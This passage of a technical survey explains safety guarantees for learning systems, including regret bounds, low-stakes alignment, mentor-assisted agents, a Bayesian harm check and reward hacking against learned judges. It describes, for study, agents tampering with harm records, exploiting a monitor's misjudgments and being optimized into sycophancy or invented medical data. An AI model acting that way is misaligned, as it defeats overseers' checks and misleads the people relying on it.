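Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, uses regret bounds differently. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) describes Christiano's plan to build capable assistants in stages. Many copies of a trusted assistant work together to supervise the training of a somewhat stronger one, which then replaces it. The FAQ lists worst-case guarantees as a major open problem. In the comments, Christiano argued that the evidence is consistent with neural networks achieving something like a regret bound in practice. If the questions change and the model does badly, its developers retrain it on the new questions until it does well again.

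The researcher Wei Dai asked what such a bound would be worth after training. If the limit on total regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and the model's regret has already reached it, the model can add very little more, whatever questions come next. With the bandit rate $\sqrt{2T}$, for example, the limit rises by only 586 between round one million and round two million. Christiano accepted the reasoning but called it extremely infeasible to reach the limit in training. Nobody knows the exact bound, and one would have to find every mistake that the model could make.

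Dai then pointed out that a model whose total regret is 1,000 below its limit could answer the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound. Repeating a task a few times therefore doesn't guarantee that at least one answer is right.

Christiano agreed but replied that one could repeat the task 1,001 times, which would still be a tiny part of the training. He wanted the bound only for average performance over a long series of questions. His main example is testing whether another model is robust. If the tester fails 10 percent of the time, 10 percent of the tests are wasted, and the others can still find the flaw. This does not mean that the tested model fails catastrophically on 10 percent of its inputs.

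The reply works for tests because a wasted test does little harm and the tester can try again, but it doesn't work for a model in use, where the 1,000 wrong answers may be the ones that matter. Christiano conceded elsewhere in the discussion that a system could do arbitrarily badly after deployment until it receives corrective data, and that such data generally come too late for catastrophic failures. The user usually can't tell how much regret is left, since that depends on how much reward the best policy would have received.

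Dai and Christiano also disagreed about the size of the bound. If the model receives a score only for the answer it gave, standard bounds are of order $\sqrt{TK\ln N}$ for $T$ rounds, $K$ possible answers and $N$ hypotheses. With $2^{100}$ hypotheses and a million rounds, that is about 12,000 for two possible answers but 263,000 for a thousand. Dai suspected that realistic tasks would need an exponential amount of feedback. Christiano expected demonstrations of good answers to remove most of the need to try answers at random, and thought experiments would show whether this works. Checking only a random sample of answers also loosens the bound. If people check 1 percent, the bound on regret over all answers is 100 times as large.

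Dai's last concern was that AI systems might incur the remaining regret after deployment, when they work much faster than people can correct them. Developers would then have to accept either a slow system or too little feedback. Christiano agreed that any machine learning system has this problem. He thought that if his plan works at all, there is a more than 50 percent chance that people's part in it can shrink to answering very small questions or disappear. Otherwise, he admitted, it was unclear whether any formal guarantee was possible.

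## Can a guarantee cover a mistake that cannot be undone?

A guarantee can cover an irreversible mistake only if it limits the total risk over the whole period of use. A daily risk that shrinks toward zero is not enough. Suppose that on day $t$, if no disaster has happened yet, the chance of one is $1/(t+1)$. The chance of surviving through day $T$ is then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{t+1}\right)=\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{T}{T+1}=\frac{1}{T+1}.$$

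On day 1,000 the daily risk is only 0.1 percent, but so is the chance of having survived that long. If the daily risk is $1/(t+1)^2$ instead, a similar cancellation gives a $(T+2)/(2T+2)$ chance of surviving through day $T$. This approaches 1/2 as $T$ grows, so the chance of surviving forever is 1/2.

If the daily risks add up to $S$, the chance of survival is at least $1 - S$ and at most $e^{-S}$. Disaster is therefore certain in the long run if $S$ is infinite, while a finite $S$ leaves some chance of surviving forever, as long as no single day is certain to be fatal. The risks $1/(t+1)^2$ add up to about 0.645, so the chance of survival is between 0.355 and 0.525.

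Many of the guarantees in earlier sections fail this test. The usual worst-case error rate in PAC learning is of order $1/n$, which has an infinite sum. A limit on the sum of squared errors does not alone ensure that the errors have a finite sum, because the squares of $1/(t+1)$ have a finite sum and the numbers themselves do not. Even a mistake bound of one allows a single fatal mistake.

### Low stakes and high stakes

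In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano uses this difference to define one part of the alignment problem. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. AI systems must also be unable to quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people.

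In the formal version, $\rho$ is the most that a single decision can change the final outcome if the system behaves well afterwards, and $k$ is the number of decisions that pass before developers can train the system on what happened. The goal is for the system's total utility after $T$ decisions to fall short of an aligned system's by $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$.

Suppose each decision can affect a billionth of everything at stake, the delay is 1,000 decisions, and the system makes a billion decisions. Ignoring constants, the shortfall is about 3 percent of the total. But if one decision can destroy everything, $\rho$ equals everything at stake, and the bound is useless from the first decision.

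Christiano argues for the bound by replacing an aligned system's decisions with the actual ones, one at a time. Each replacement adds a loss equal to the difference between one good decision and one actual decision, so the total shortfall is a sum of separate losses that training can reduce. If the developers could measure these losses exactly and the training problem were convex, meaning that it had no misleading local optima, standard training would achieve the $\sqrt{T}$ rate. For neural networks, Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar.

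Things could still go badly wrong in a low-stakes world. Christiano describes one in which every big change takes thousands of small steps, and people can't understand any of the steps. A regret bound would help there only if the training objective captured the harm in each step.

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. He therefore measures an algorithm by two numbers, its probability of causing a catastrophe and its reward if it causes none. During training, a judge can say whether any sequence of observations and actions is catastrophic, even one that has never occurred.

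With unlimited computing power, this judge would be enough. Before each real episode, the developers would search every possible environment for one in which the agent acts catastrophically, train the agent on that case, and repeat until they found no more. A good learner needs only a limited number of such corrections. A bound on total mistakes is useful again here because the mistakes happen in simulation, where they do no harm.

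But the search takes exponential time. Adversarial training replaces it with a second system that learns to find bad cases, but that system can miss some. A commenter added that the judge can't rely on outcomes alone, because some environment would produce the forbidden outcome whatever the agent did, and then no agent could pass.

### Why exploration leads into traps

An agent often can't find the dangers in its environment by simulation, because it doesn't know which environment it is in. It may have to learn by trying things. A trap is a state from which it can never again do as well as it could have done.

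*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two actions. One permanently leads to a reward of 1 per step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Whatever the agent does, there is a version of the problem in which it chooses wrongly with probability at least 1/2 and loses about $T/2$ on average over $T$ steps. No regret bound that grows more slowly than $T$ can therefore hold for both versions.

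This argument does not apply to asymptotic optimality, because asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with the best it can still do from its current situation. Once the agent is stuck with zero reward, every action is equally good, so the agent counts as optimal. Meeting such an undemanding standard may still be unsafe.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1 in the long run (the "No Heaven" assumption). Then, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

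An event is accessible if a recognizable kind of situation keeps recurring and there is a computable plan of some fixed length that causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$ whenever the agent follows it from such a situation. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to get itself destroyed. Cohen and his coauthors call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent could hardly lose that ability without losing most of its others.

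The proof shows that the agent must try every such plan infinitely often.

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only five times, although the opportunity keeps coming back.
2. Another environment is identical up to the sixth try and gives maximal reward forever after it. This environment is computable too, so the agent must also be asymptotically optimal there.
3. The agent never makes the sixth try, so it behaves the same way in both environments. In the second one, its value stays below 1 even though a value of 1 is within reach at every new opportunity. This contradicts asymptotic optimality.

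If each try is fatal with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of surviving $N$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is less than 0.005 percent after 10,000 tries. If the tries become rarer but never stop, the risk on a typical day may go to zero, but the sum of the risks over all days is still infinite, as with $1/(t+1)$.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) had already constructed such an agent for bounded horizons in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. A version of the theorem also covers weakly optimal agents, such as Thompson sampling, if the dangerous opportunity takes up a fixed share of all time.

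The theorem is itself an eventual statement, so it does not specify when the agent will be destroyed. It also depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible, including ones in which the sixth jump off a cliff leads to paradise. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He later realized that he could not be asymptotically optimal, because he never tried it.

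This makes it seem more sensible that the Bayesian agent gives up exploring, which looked like a flaw in the previous section. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, another try would lower its expected value to at most 0.455, so the agent stops. It may miss a large reward, but it no longer has to test every possibility.

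### Asking for help

An agent can also learn about a danger from someone who already knows how to avoid it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that sees an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving all $T$ rounds, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality we only find out whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

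The agent can transfer what it learns to similar inputs. If it takes the mentor's action for one input and uses it for another at distance $r$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $Lr$, for some constant $L$. Plaut and his coauthors call this local generalization.

However, asking some questions is not enough in general. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks its mentor goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

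The proof spreads the danger over many small risks. Suppose a million inputs fall at random between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks at most 1,000 questions. The range is divided into 31,623 sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each. A question about one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in at least 96 percent of the sections. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 63,000, but the agent takes almost half a million of them, so its chance of surviving is about 2 percent.

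The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is also enough if no small set of inputs is too likely.

- It asks at random in a small share of rounds and uses the answers to train an ordinary online learner, which limits the number of wrong actions.
- It also asks whenever the action it is about to take has no precedent nearby, meaning no similar input for which the mentor chose that action. This limits the risk of each wrong action.

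Ignoring constants and logarithms, if the inputs are single numbers and $T$ is a million, this gives about 100 wrong actions, each with a risk of at most about 1 in 10,000. The total risk beyond the mentor's own is about 1 percent. As $T$ grows, both this total and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question go to zero. The total is smaller for a longer planned lifetime because the agent then sets a stricter standard for what counts as nearby. It doesn't shrink as the agent gets older.

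The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the method to environments where each action affects what happens next and some actions lead into traps. Regret is now the difference between the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point and the agent's total reward. One wrong step can eliminate all later reward, so the bound on lost survival chances is multiplied by about $T$. Total regret therefore no longer goes to zero, but it and the number of questions both still grow more slowly than $T$.

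The table shows the bounds for a million rounds, again without constants and logarithms.

| Numbers per input | Lost chance of survival (2024) | Rounds with questions (2024) | Lost reward per step, and steps with questions (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 53% |

When inputs have ten dimensions, the 2024 bound on lost survival takes $10^{42}$ rounds to fall to 1 percent. The agent has to ask about every region of the input space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that examples collected in advance could help.

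Both results are uniform over the mentor's possible policies and over all payoffs that satisfy local generalization, but they guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. They also assume that the agent can measure exactly how far a new input is from earlier ones. In practice, the agent would have to recognize unfamiliar situations reliably, which is a major open problem. Without local generalization, the agent might have to match the mentor in every round, and no algorithm can guarantee that in general.

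### Answering only when certain

"Knows what it knows" learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008, sets a stricter standard. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every answer the learner gives over the whole run must be accurate to within a chosen tolerance. The learner may instead say "I don't know" and then see the answer, but only a limited number of times.

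For a finite class without noise, the learner can answer when all remaining hypotheses agree and say "I don't know" otherwise. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner says it at most $|H|-1$ times. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so no answer is wrong.

A learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" far more often than the halving algorithm makes mistakes. Take the sequences that switch from 0 to 1 on some day from 1 to 1,024. The halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes on them. If the questions go through the days in order and the switch comes on the last day, the cautious learner has to say "I don't know" 1,023 times, because on each of those days exactly one remaining hypothesis disagrees with the rest. If the class instead has one hypothesis for each whole number $k$, under which only input $k$ has label 1, there is no limit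 on how many times the cautious learner may have to say "I don't know", although a learner that may make mistakes needs to make at most one.

Other classes require far fewer admissions of ignorance. If the answer is an unknown linear function of 20 measurements, again without noise, 20 are enough. When a new input is a linear combination of earlier ones, the learner can calculate the answer. Otherwise it admits ignorance, and the answer it receives determines the function in one more of the 20 dimensions.

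A uniform bound limits how many times the learner can say "I don't know", but not when, so someone must always be available to answer. That is inconvenient but not dangerous, provided the situation can wait for an answer. The guarantee depends heavily on realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the class. If it is not, all the remaining hypotheses can agree on the same fatal answer.

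### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) relaxes the demand for unanimity. Its Bayesian agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability, keeps the top ones until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total probability, and chooses the policy whose worst case across those models is best. The agent hands the decision to a mentor if no policy has a worst-case value above zero, or sometimes if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

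The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, whether or not the designers can describe it. The true world $\mu$ has a pessimistic twin $\mu_E$, which is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. If the twin has prior weight $w(\mu_E)$, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

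Until $E$ happens, the evidence fits the twin and the truth equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The truth rarely loses much weight, as shown below, so the twin usually stays among the models the agent considers. Causing $E$ is worth nothing under the twin, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

The limit covers the agent's whole lifetime, but it depends on the event. Suppose the twin has a weight of $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion. To keep the failure probability below 1 percent, the agent may ignore at most 9 parts in a trillion of its posterior. An event that takes 10 more bits to describe would typically make the twin's weight 1,024 times smaller, and the share the agent may ignore would shrink by the same factor. No $\beta$ below 1 is enough for every event. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period under the mentor's control could raise the weight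 of the true model before the agent starts to act.

The theorem also leaves a gap, because $E$ can still happen when the mentor chooses the action. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, and the agent learns to prefer the one with more reward. Let $E$ be the event that an observer becomes 99 percent sure the choices are biased. A mentor acting alone would probably never cause $E$, but with the agent $E$ is certain to happen eventually. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't take the final action that causes $E$, so the mentor usually does. We therefore have to trust the mentor in situations the agent has led to, as well as in those the mentor would have reached alone.

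The agent's value is at least the mentor's in the limit, and the chance that it asks for help goes to zero, but neither result includes a rate of convergence. The same holds for Mentee, an agent by Cohen and colleagues that leaves all exploration to its mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more.

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, from 2019, does have a regret bound, but for a much smaller world, with finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses, one of which is true. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. The mentor must never take an unsafe action, and must have some chance of taking the best one. A mentor who picks the best action 1 percent of the time will show it after 100 demonstrations on average, and the agent can then do better than the mentor. According to Plaut and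 colleagues, average regret goes to zero as the agent cares about an ever longer future, but the bound grows in proportion to the number of states. If no state ever came up twice, the agent would never have an earlier action by the mentor to copy.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

A separate safety check could block dangerous actions regardless of what the agent proposing them wants. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper limit on the true probability that an action causes harm, using a Bayesian's beliefs about a countable set of theories. They assume that one of the theories is true and has positive prior weight. If we followed the most pessimistic theory, we would never underestimate the probability of harm, but we could take almost no actions. The problem is to decide which theories are too unlikely to matter.

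If the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, the true theory has the highest posterior weight from some time $N$ onward. From then on, the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm gives a safe estimate, one at least as high as the true harm, because its product is at least the true theory's and its weight is no larger.

But the guarantee holds only from time $N$ onward, and the result doesn't specify $N$, which depends on the truth and on the data. Before then, the estimate may be far too low. With further assumptions, one can estimate how long the truth takes to outweigh a given rival. If the rival starts with $2^{20}$ times as much weight, and each observation favors the truth by 0.01 nats on average, their weights become equal after about 1,390 observations. The closer the rival's predictions are to the truth, the longer this takes.

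An agent's observations are usually not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. In this general case the truth may never come out on top, but it also rarely loses much weight. Let $w_t$ be the posterior weight of the truth after $t$ observations. If the truth gives the next observation $z$ probability $\mu(z)$ and the mixture of all theories gives it $M(z)$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{1}{w_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{w_t}\cdot\frac{M(z)}{\mu(z)}.$$

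If we average the right-hand side over $z$ using the true probabilities, the factors $\mu(z)$ cancel, leaving $1/w_t$ times a sum of the mixture's probabilities. That sum is at most 1, so $1/w_t$ never increases on average, whatever the theories are.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how high such a quantity can ever climb. Think of $1/w_t$ as the price of a share whose expected price never rises. We buy the share at $1/w_0$ and sell it if the price ever reaches $\lambda$. On average we can't get back more than we paid, so the probability of ever reaching $\lambda$ is at most $(1/w_0)/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 1/(\delta w_0)$ gives

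$$\Pr\big[\,w_t \ge \delta w_0 \text{ for all } t\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

A single failure probability $\delta$ covers all times at once.

To get the harm bound, rank the theories by posterior weight. Keep each theory whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it, and call the resulting set $I_t^\alpha$. Since the combined weight is at most 1, the set contains every theory with a weight of at least $\alpha$. If $\alpha < \delta w_0$, the truth is therefore always in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. Writing $h_i(x)$ for the probability of harm from action $x$ at time $t$ under theory $i$, and $h_\mu(x)$ for the true probability, we get

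$$\Pr\Big[\,h_\mu(x)\le\max_{i\in I_t^\alpha}h_i(x)\ \text{ for all } t \text{ and } x\,\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

Suppose the truth has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and $\delta$ is 0.01. The inequality then allows its posterior weight to fall to about $10^{-8}$, so the safety check has to include theories with posterior weights that small. If the most likely theory has a posterior weight of 1/2, the set can contain up to about 52 million theories. An action is blocked if any one of them predicts harm.

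No general argument can remove this burden. Bengio and colleagues describe a case with one rival theory. The first observation has probability $\delta$ under the true theory and 1 under the rival, and the two theories make the same predictions from then on. With probability $\delta$, that observation occurs, and the true theory's weight falls nearly as far as the inequality allows and never recovers.

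The bound is uniform over times and actions but pointwise over theories. This is because the right $\alpha$ depends on the prior weight of the truth, which the user doesn't know. With $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, the bound fails with a probability of about 1 percent if the truth has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$. If the prior weight is $2^{-30}$, the formula gives no guarantee.

The bound also limits the harm from each action separately, so the user still has to limit the total. Suppose the check allows any action with an estimated risk of at most 0.1 percent. After a million such actions, disaster could be almost certain. One solution is to allow a risk of at most $0.01/(t(t+1))$ on action $t$. These limits add up to 0.01, so the total probability of harm is at most $0.01+\delta$. The agent can then keep acting only if it finds actions that look safer and safer under every theory in the set.

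The method can also offer some protection against an agent that tampers with the records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the records show harm. While the records are correct, the data cannot favor either theory, so with a small enough $\alpha$, both probably stay in the set until the records first fail. If the first theory counts tampering as a harm, the check can block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence against the true theory.

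### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit with ten arms. A hidden string of ten bits determines the average rewards, so there are 1,024 theories, all with equal prior weight. The bandit explodes and ends the game if a reward exceeds a threshold, so seeking reward conflicts directly with safety. Each game lasts at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games per setting.

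One experiment compared safety checks that reject any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit $C$. With $C = 0.1$, even a check that knew the true probabilities allowed many deaths, because a 10 percent risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93 percent chance of dying overall.

When $\alpha$ is near 1, the check based on the general bound uses few theories and rarely rejects an arm, so the agent dies often. When $\alpha$ is near 0, it rejects almost every arm, so the agent rarely dies but earns little. At intermediate values, it performs about as well as a simple check that averages the predicted harm over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The check for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold here, is about as cautious as the general check with a small $\alpha$.

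A guarantee with $\delta = 0.01$ would need $\alpha$ below about 0.00001 here. At larger values, the estimate still met or exceeded the true risk much more often than the theory requires. But for arms with a true risk of 50 percent, the estimate was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large, so the high overall success rate came from the less dangerous arms. For safety, accurate estimates for dangerous actions matter more than a high success rate over all actions.

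The experiment had few enough theories to consider every one, but a realistic set would be far too large for that. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to find the most alarming plausible theory. The system may also need to work with theories that describe only part of the world, as infra-Bayesianism does. People would have to define harm in ordinary language, and the system would have to track the different things they might have meant.

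Each of these steps introduces errors that the theorem doesn't cover. If a neural network estimates the risk, an agent might learn to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for this.

The check also comes with no limit on excessive caution. A simple theory can fit any amount of data and still predict that some harmless action would be disastrous. If the check blocks that action every time, the agent never collects the evidence that would refute the theory. One suggestion is that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions, as in the work of Cohen and Hutter, but nobody has yet combined such demonstrations with the check to prove a bound on how much useful activity it would prevent.

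## Does a small average error limit the harm on rare inputs?

A small average error doesn't limit the harm on rare inputs unless something else limits how often those inputs occur and how much damage each failure can do. Suppose a system answers a billion queries and is wrong on one in a million. It makes about 1,000 mistakes, and the error rate doesn't determine which queries it gets wrong. If no mistake costs more than 10 dollars, the damage is at most about 10,000 dollars, but the same error rate is also possible when one of the mistakes is a fatal medical dose.

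PAC guarantees don't limit the harm on rare inputs because they bound only an average over inputs. If a kind of query has probability one in ten million, failing on every such query adds only 0.0000001 to the error rate. Tests can also miss these failures. A query of this kind has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a test of a million queries, but it will appear about 100 times in a billion.

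### When the inputs change

Let $e(x)$ be the chance of an error on input $x$. Developers measure the average error under a distribution $P$, and people then use the system under another distribution $Q$. Suppose no input is more than $C$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$. Then

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,e(x)=\sum_x \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x)\,e(x)\;\le\; C\sum_x P(x)\,e(x).$$

The new error is at most $C$ times the old one. If the old error is $10^{-6}$ and $C = 10^5$, the bound is 0.1. If $C$ is $10^6$ or more, the bound is at least 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1.

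This inequality holds wherever the errors fall, so a user can apply it without knowing the system's weak points. It can't be tightened in general, because all the errors may fall on the inputs whose probability rises the most. In the earlier threshold example, the learned rule was wrong only on a slice containing half a percent of the inputs. If people use the rule only on that slice, those inputs become 200 times as likely and the error rate rises from half a percent to 100 percent, which equals the bound.

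An attacker who always sends the same input raises its probability from $p$ to 1, so $C$ is $1/p$. With a million equally likely inputs, an average error of $10^{-8}$ limits the error on each one to 1 percent. A small enough average error protects every input in a finite set, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens, and no feasible test could establish an average small enough to protect all of them.

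### Why optimization raises the ratio

Developers change the distribution of a system's outputs whenever they select for a high score. In the simplest method, the system generates $n$ answers and a judge, usually another model, selects the one it scores highest. An answer can win only if it is among the $n$, so its probability rises at most $n$-fold. Suppose one answer in a million is bad and the judge scores every bad answer above every good one. Selecting from 100,000 answers then gives a bad answer about 9.5 percent of the time, close to the limit of 10 percent.

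The ratio also multiplies over a series of steps. An agent that doubles the probability of each of 20 actions makes the whole series about a million times as likely.

Training against a judge has a similar effect. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use the standard idealization that training a model $\pi$ against a score $f$, with a penalty for moving away from $\pi$, produces

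$$\pi_f(x)\ \propto\ \pi(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the optimization. In their simplest example, good outputs have a true reward of 0 and bad outputs have a true reward of $-1$, but the judge gives bad outputs a higher score than good ones. Let the judge's scores be 1 and 0, and let the original model produce a bad output once in a million times. The judge's mean squared error on the original model's outputs is then only 0.000004.

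| Strength $\beta$ | Largest ratio $C$ | Share of bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 10 | about 21,600 | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | about 500,000 | about 50% |
| 20 | about 998,000 | 99.8% |

The judge is the same in every row. It looks almost perfect in a test on the original model's outputs, but strong optimization against it produces almost entirely bad outputs.

### Regret from learned rewards

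The judge in this example is a learned reward, a stand-in that developers train or prompt to imitate human judgments, but regret is still measured in true reward. Joar Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* covers how close a learned reward must be to the true one before it is safe to optimize, which learning methods get that close, and how much data they need. The papers it lists include *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*.

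If accuracy on typical data isn't enough, one could instead measure the distance between the two reward functions themselves, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) propose in *STARC*. A plain numerical distance would be misleading. Multiplying a reward function by 100 doesn't change how it ranks policies, but the result can be far from the original. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by $-0.001$ gives two functions that are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. A STARC distance therefore first removes differences that never affect the ranking of policies, then puts both functions on the same scale, and then compares them.

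Suppose this distance between the true reward and the learned one is $d$, and training moves from any policy to another that scores at least as high under the learned reward. The loss of true reward is at most $U \cdot d$ times the gap between the best and worst policies, where the constant $U$ depends on the environment but not on the rewards or policies. Skalse and colleagues also prove that for some pair of policies the loss is at least a fixed multiple of $d$, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

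This guarantee is uniform over policies, so it holds however hard the developers optimize. Its proof covers only finite sets of states and actions. The distance is hard to use as a safety check because calculating it requires the true reward, which the learned one was supposed to replace. Even when both rewards are available, sampling noise can make the estimated distance very inaccurate. In a simulated robot arm, two rewards whose true distance was 0 had an estimated distance of 0.90, compared with 1.71 for two opposite rewards.

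Dandapanthula and colleagues bound regret with a limited number of true labels instead. Developers draw outputs from some distribution $\rho$, ask experts to score them, correct the judge and then optimize against it. Let $V$ be the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error under $\rho$. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between an output's probability under an optimized model and its probability under $\rho$, where the optimized models include those for the corrected judge, the true reward and every blend of the two. If regret also counts the penalty for leaving the original model, it is at most

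$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,C\,V.$$

With $\beta = 10$ and $V = 10^{-6}$, the limit is 0.005 if $C$ is 1,000 but 0.5 if $C$ is 100,000.

The developers can lower $C$ by choosing better outputs to label. The "envelope" distribution gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability that any plausible optimized model gives it. No other distribution has a smaller worst-case ratio. If a distribution $\rho$ has worst-case ratio $C$, then $C\rho(x)$ is at least that highest probability for every $x$. Summing over all $x$ shows that $C$ is at least the sum of the highest probabilities, and the envelope's worst-case ratio equals that sum.

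In one experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user had endorsed a wrong answer, and the judge favored agreement with the user. Optimizing the model against the judge raised its error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 percent. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33 percent, because 97 percent of those labels were for correct answers. Using 256 labels from the envelope instead reduced the error rate to 2.1 percent.

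Another experiment used eight labels to correct a judge that gave higher scores to medical notes with recorded vital signs. When the labels came from ordinary notes, training raised the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 1.6 to 19.8 percent. When the labels came from the envelope, the share after training was 1.0 percent. The reference scores came from another language model, not from physicians.

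The envelope's guarantee assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that users typically can't verify this. The assumption matters most for outputs that nobody has scored, and optimization may favor those outputs.

### Optimizing less

Developers can also keep an imperfect reward and limit how hard they optimize it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from a known correlation $r$ between the learned and true rewards under the original policy. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, the true reward is $r$ times the learned one plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Optimization may push this remainder down, but only as far as the change in the policy allows. If the average learned reward rises by $g$, the true reward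 therefore changes by at least

$$r g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the average squared probability ratio under the original policy, minus 1, which is never more than $C-1$.

The table applies this to a simple policy that samples from the top fraction of the original outputs, ranked by learned reward. It assumes a correlation of 0.9 and learned rewards that follow a bell curve.

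| Fraction kept | Rise in learned reward | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | +0.46 |
| 20% | 1.40 | +0.64 |
| 10% | 1.75 | +0.52 |
| 5% | 2.06 | +0.18 |
| 1% | 2.67 | −1.78 |

Selecting less than about the top 20 percent of outputs makes the guarantee worse, even though the learned reward keeps rising. Actual results may be much better than the guarantee. For example, if the remainder averages zero among the top 1 percent of outputs, the true reward rises by 2.4.

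*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) derives a rule for when to stop training on a learned reward. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, and a reward as a direction in the same space. Training moves the point toward higher learned reward until it reaches the edge of the set of possible policies, and then along that edge. If the learned and true rewards are at most an angle $\theta$ apart, and the point is moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the learned reward, then the angle between its movement and the true reward can be as large as $\varphi+\theta$. Once this sum exceeds 90 degrees, the true reward can start to fall. The rule is therefore to stop when the learned reward's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times its steepest possible rate, which is half that rate when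 $\theta = 30$ degrees.

In 19.3 percent of 30,400 trials in small simulated environments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimization continued. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than $\theta$, the result can be as bad as with unrestricted optimization.

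Like the pessimistic agent in the previous section, a pessimistic learner judges each policy by its worst case, here its lowest value under any reward function that fits the data well. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) explains that this learner's regret bound needs less coverage than that of a greedy learner, which maximizes the learned reward. A greedy learner may pick any policy whose learned reward is too high, so the data must cover all such policies. If the data cover the best policy well, a pessimistic learner can reject a rare option whose value is uncertain. But it needs to know which policy produced the data and how badly its class of reward functions may fit the truth. A limit on this misfit that holds in every case can be too loose to be useful.

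### Quantilizers

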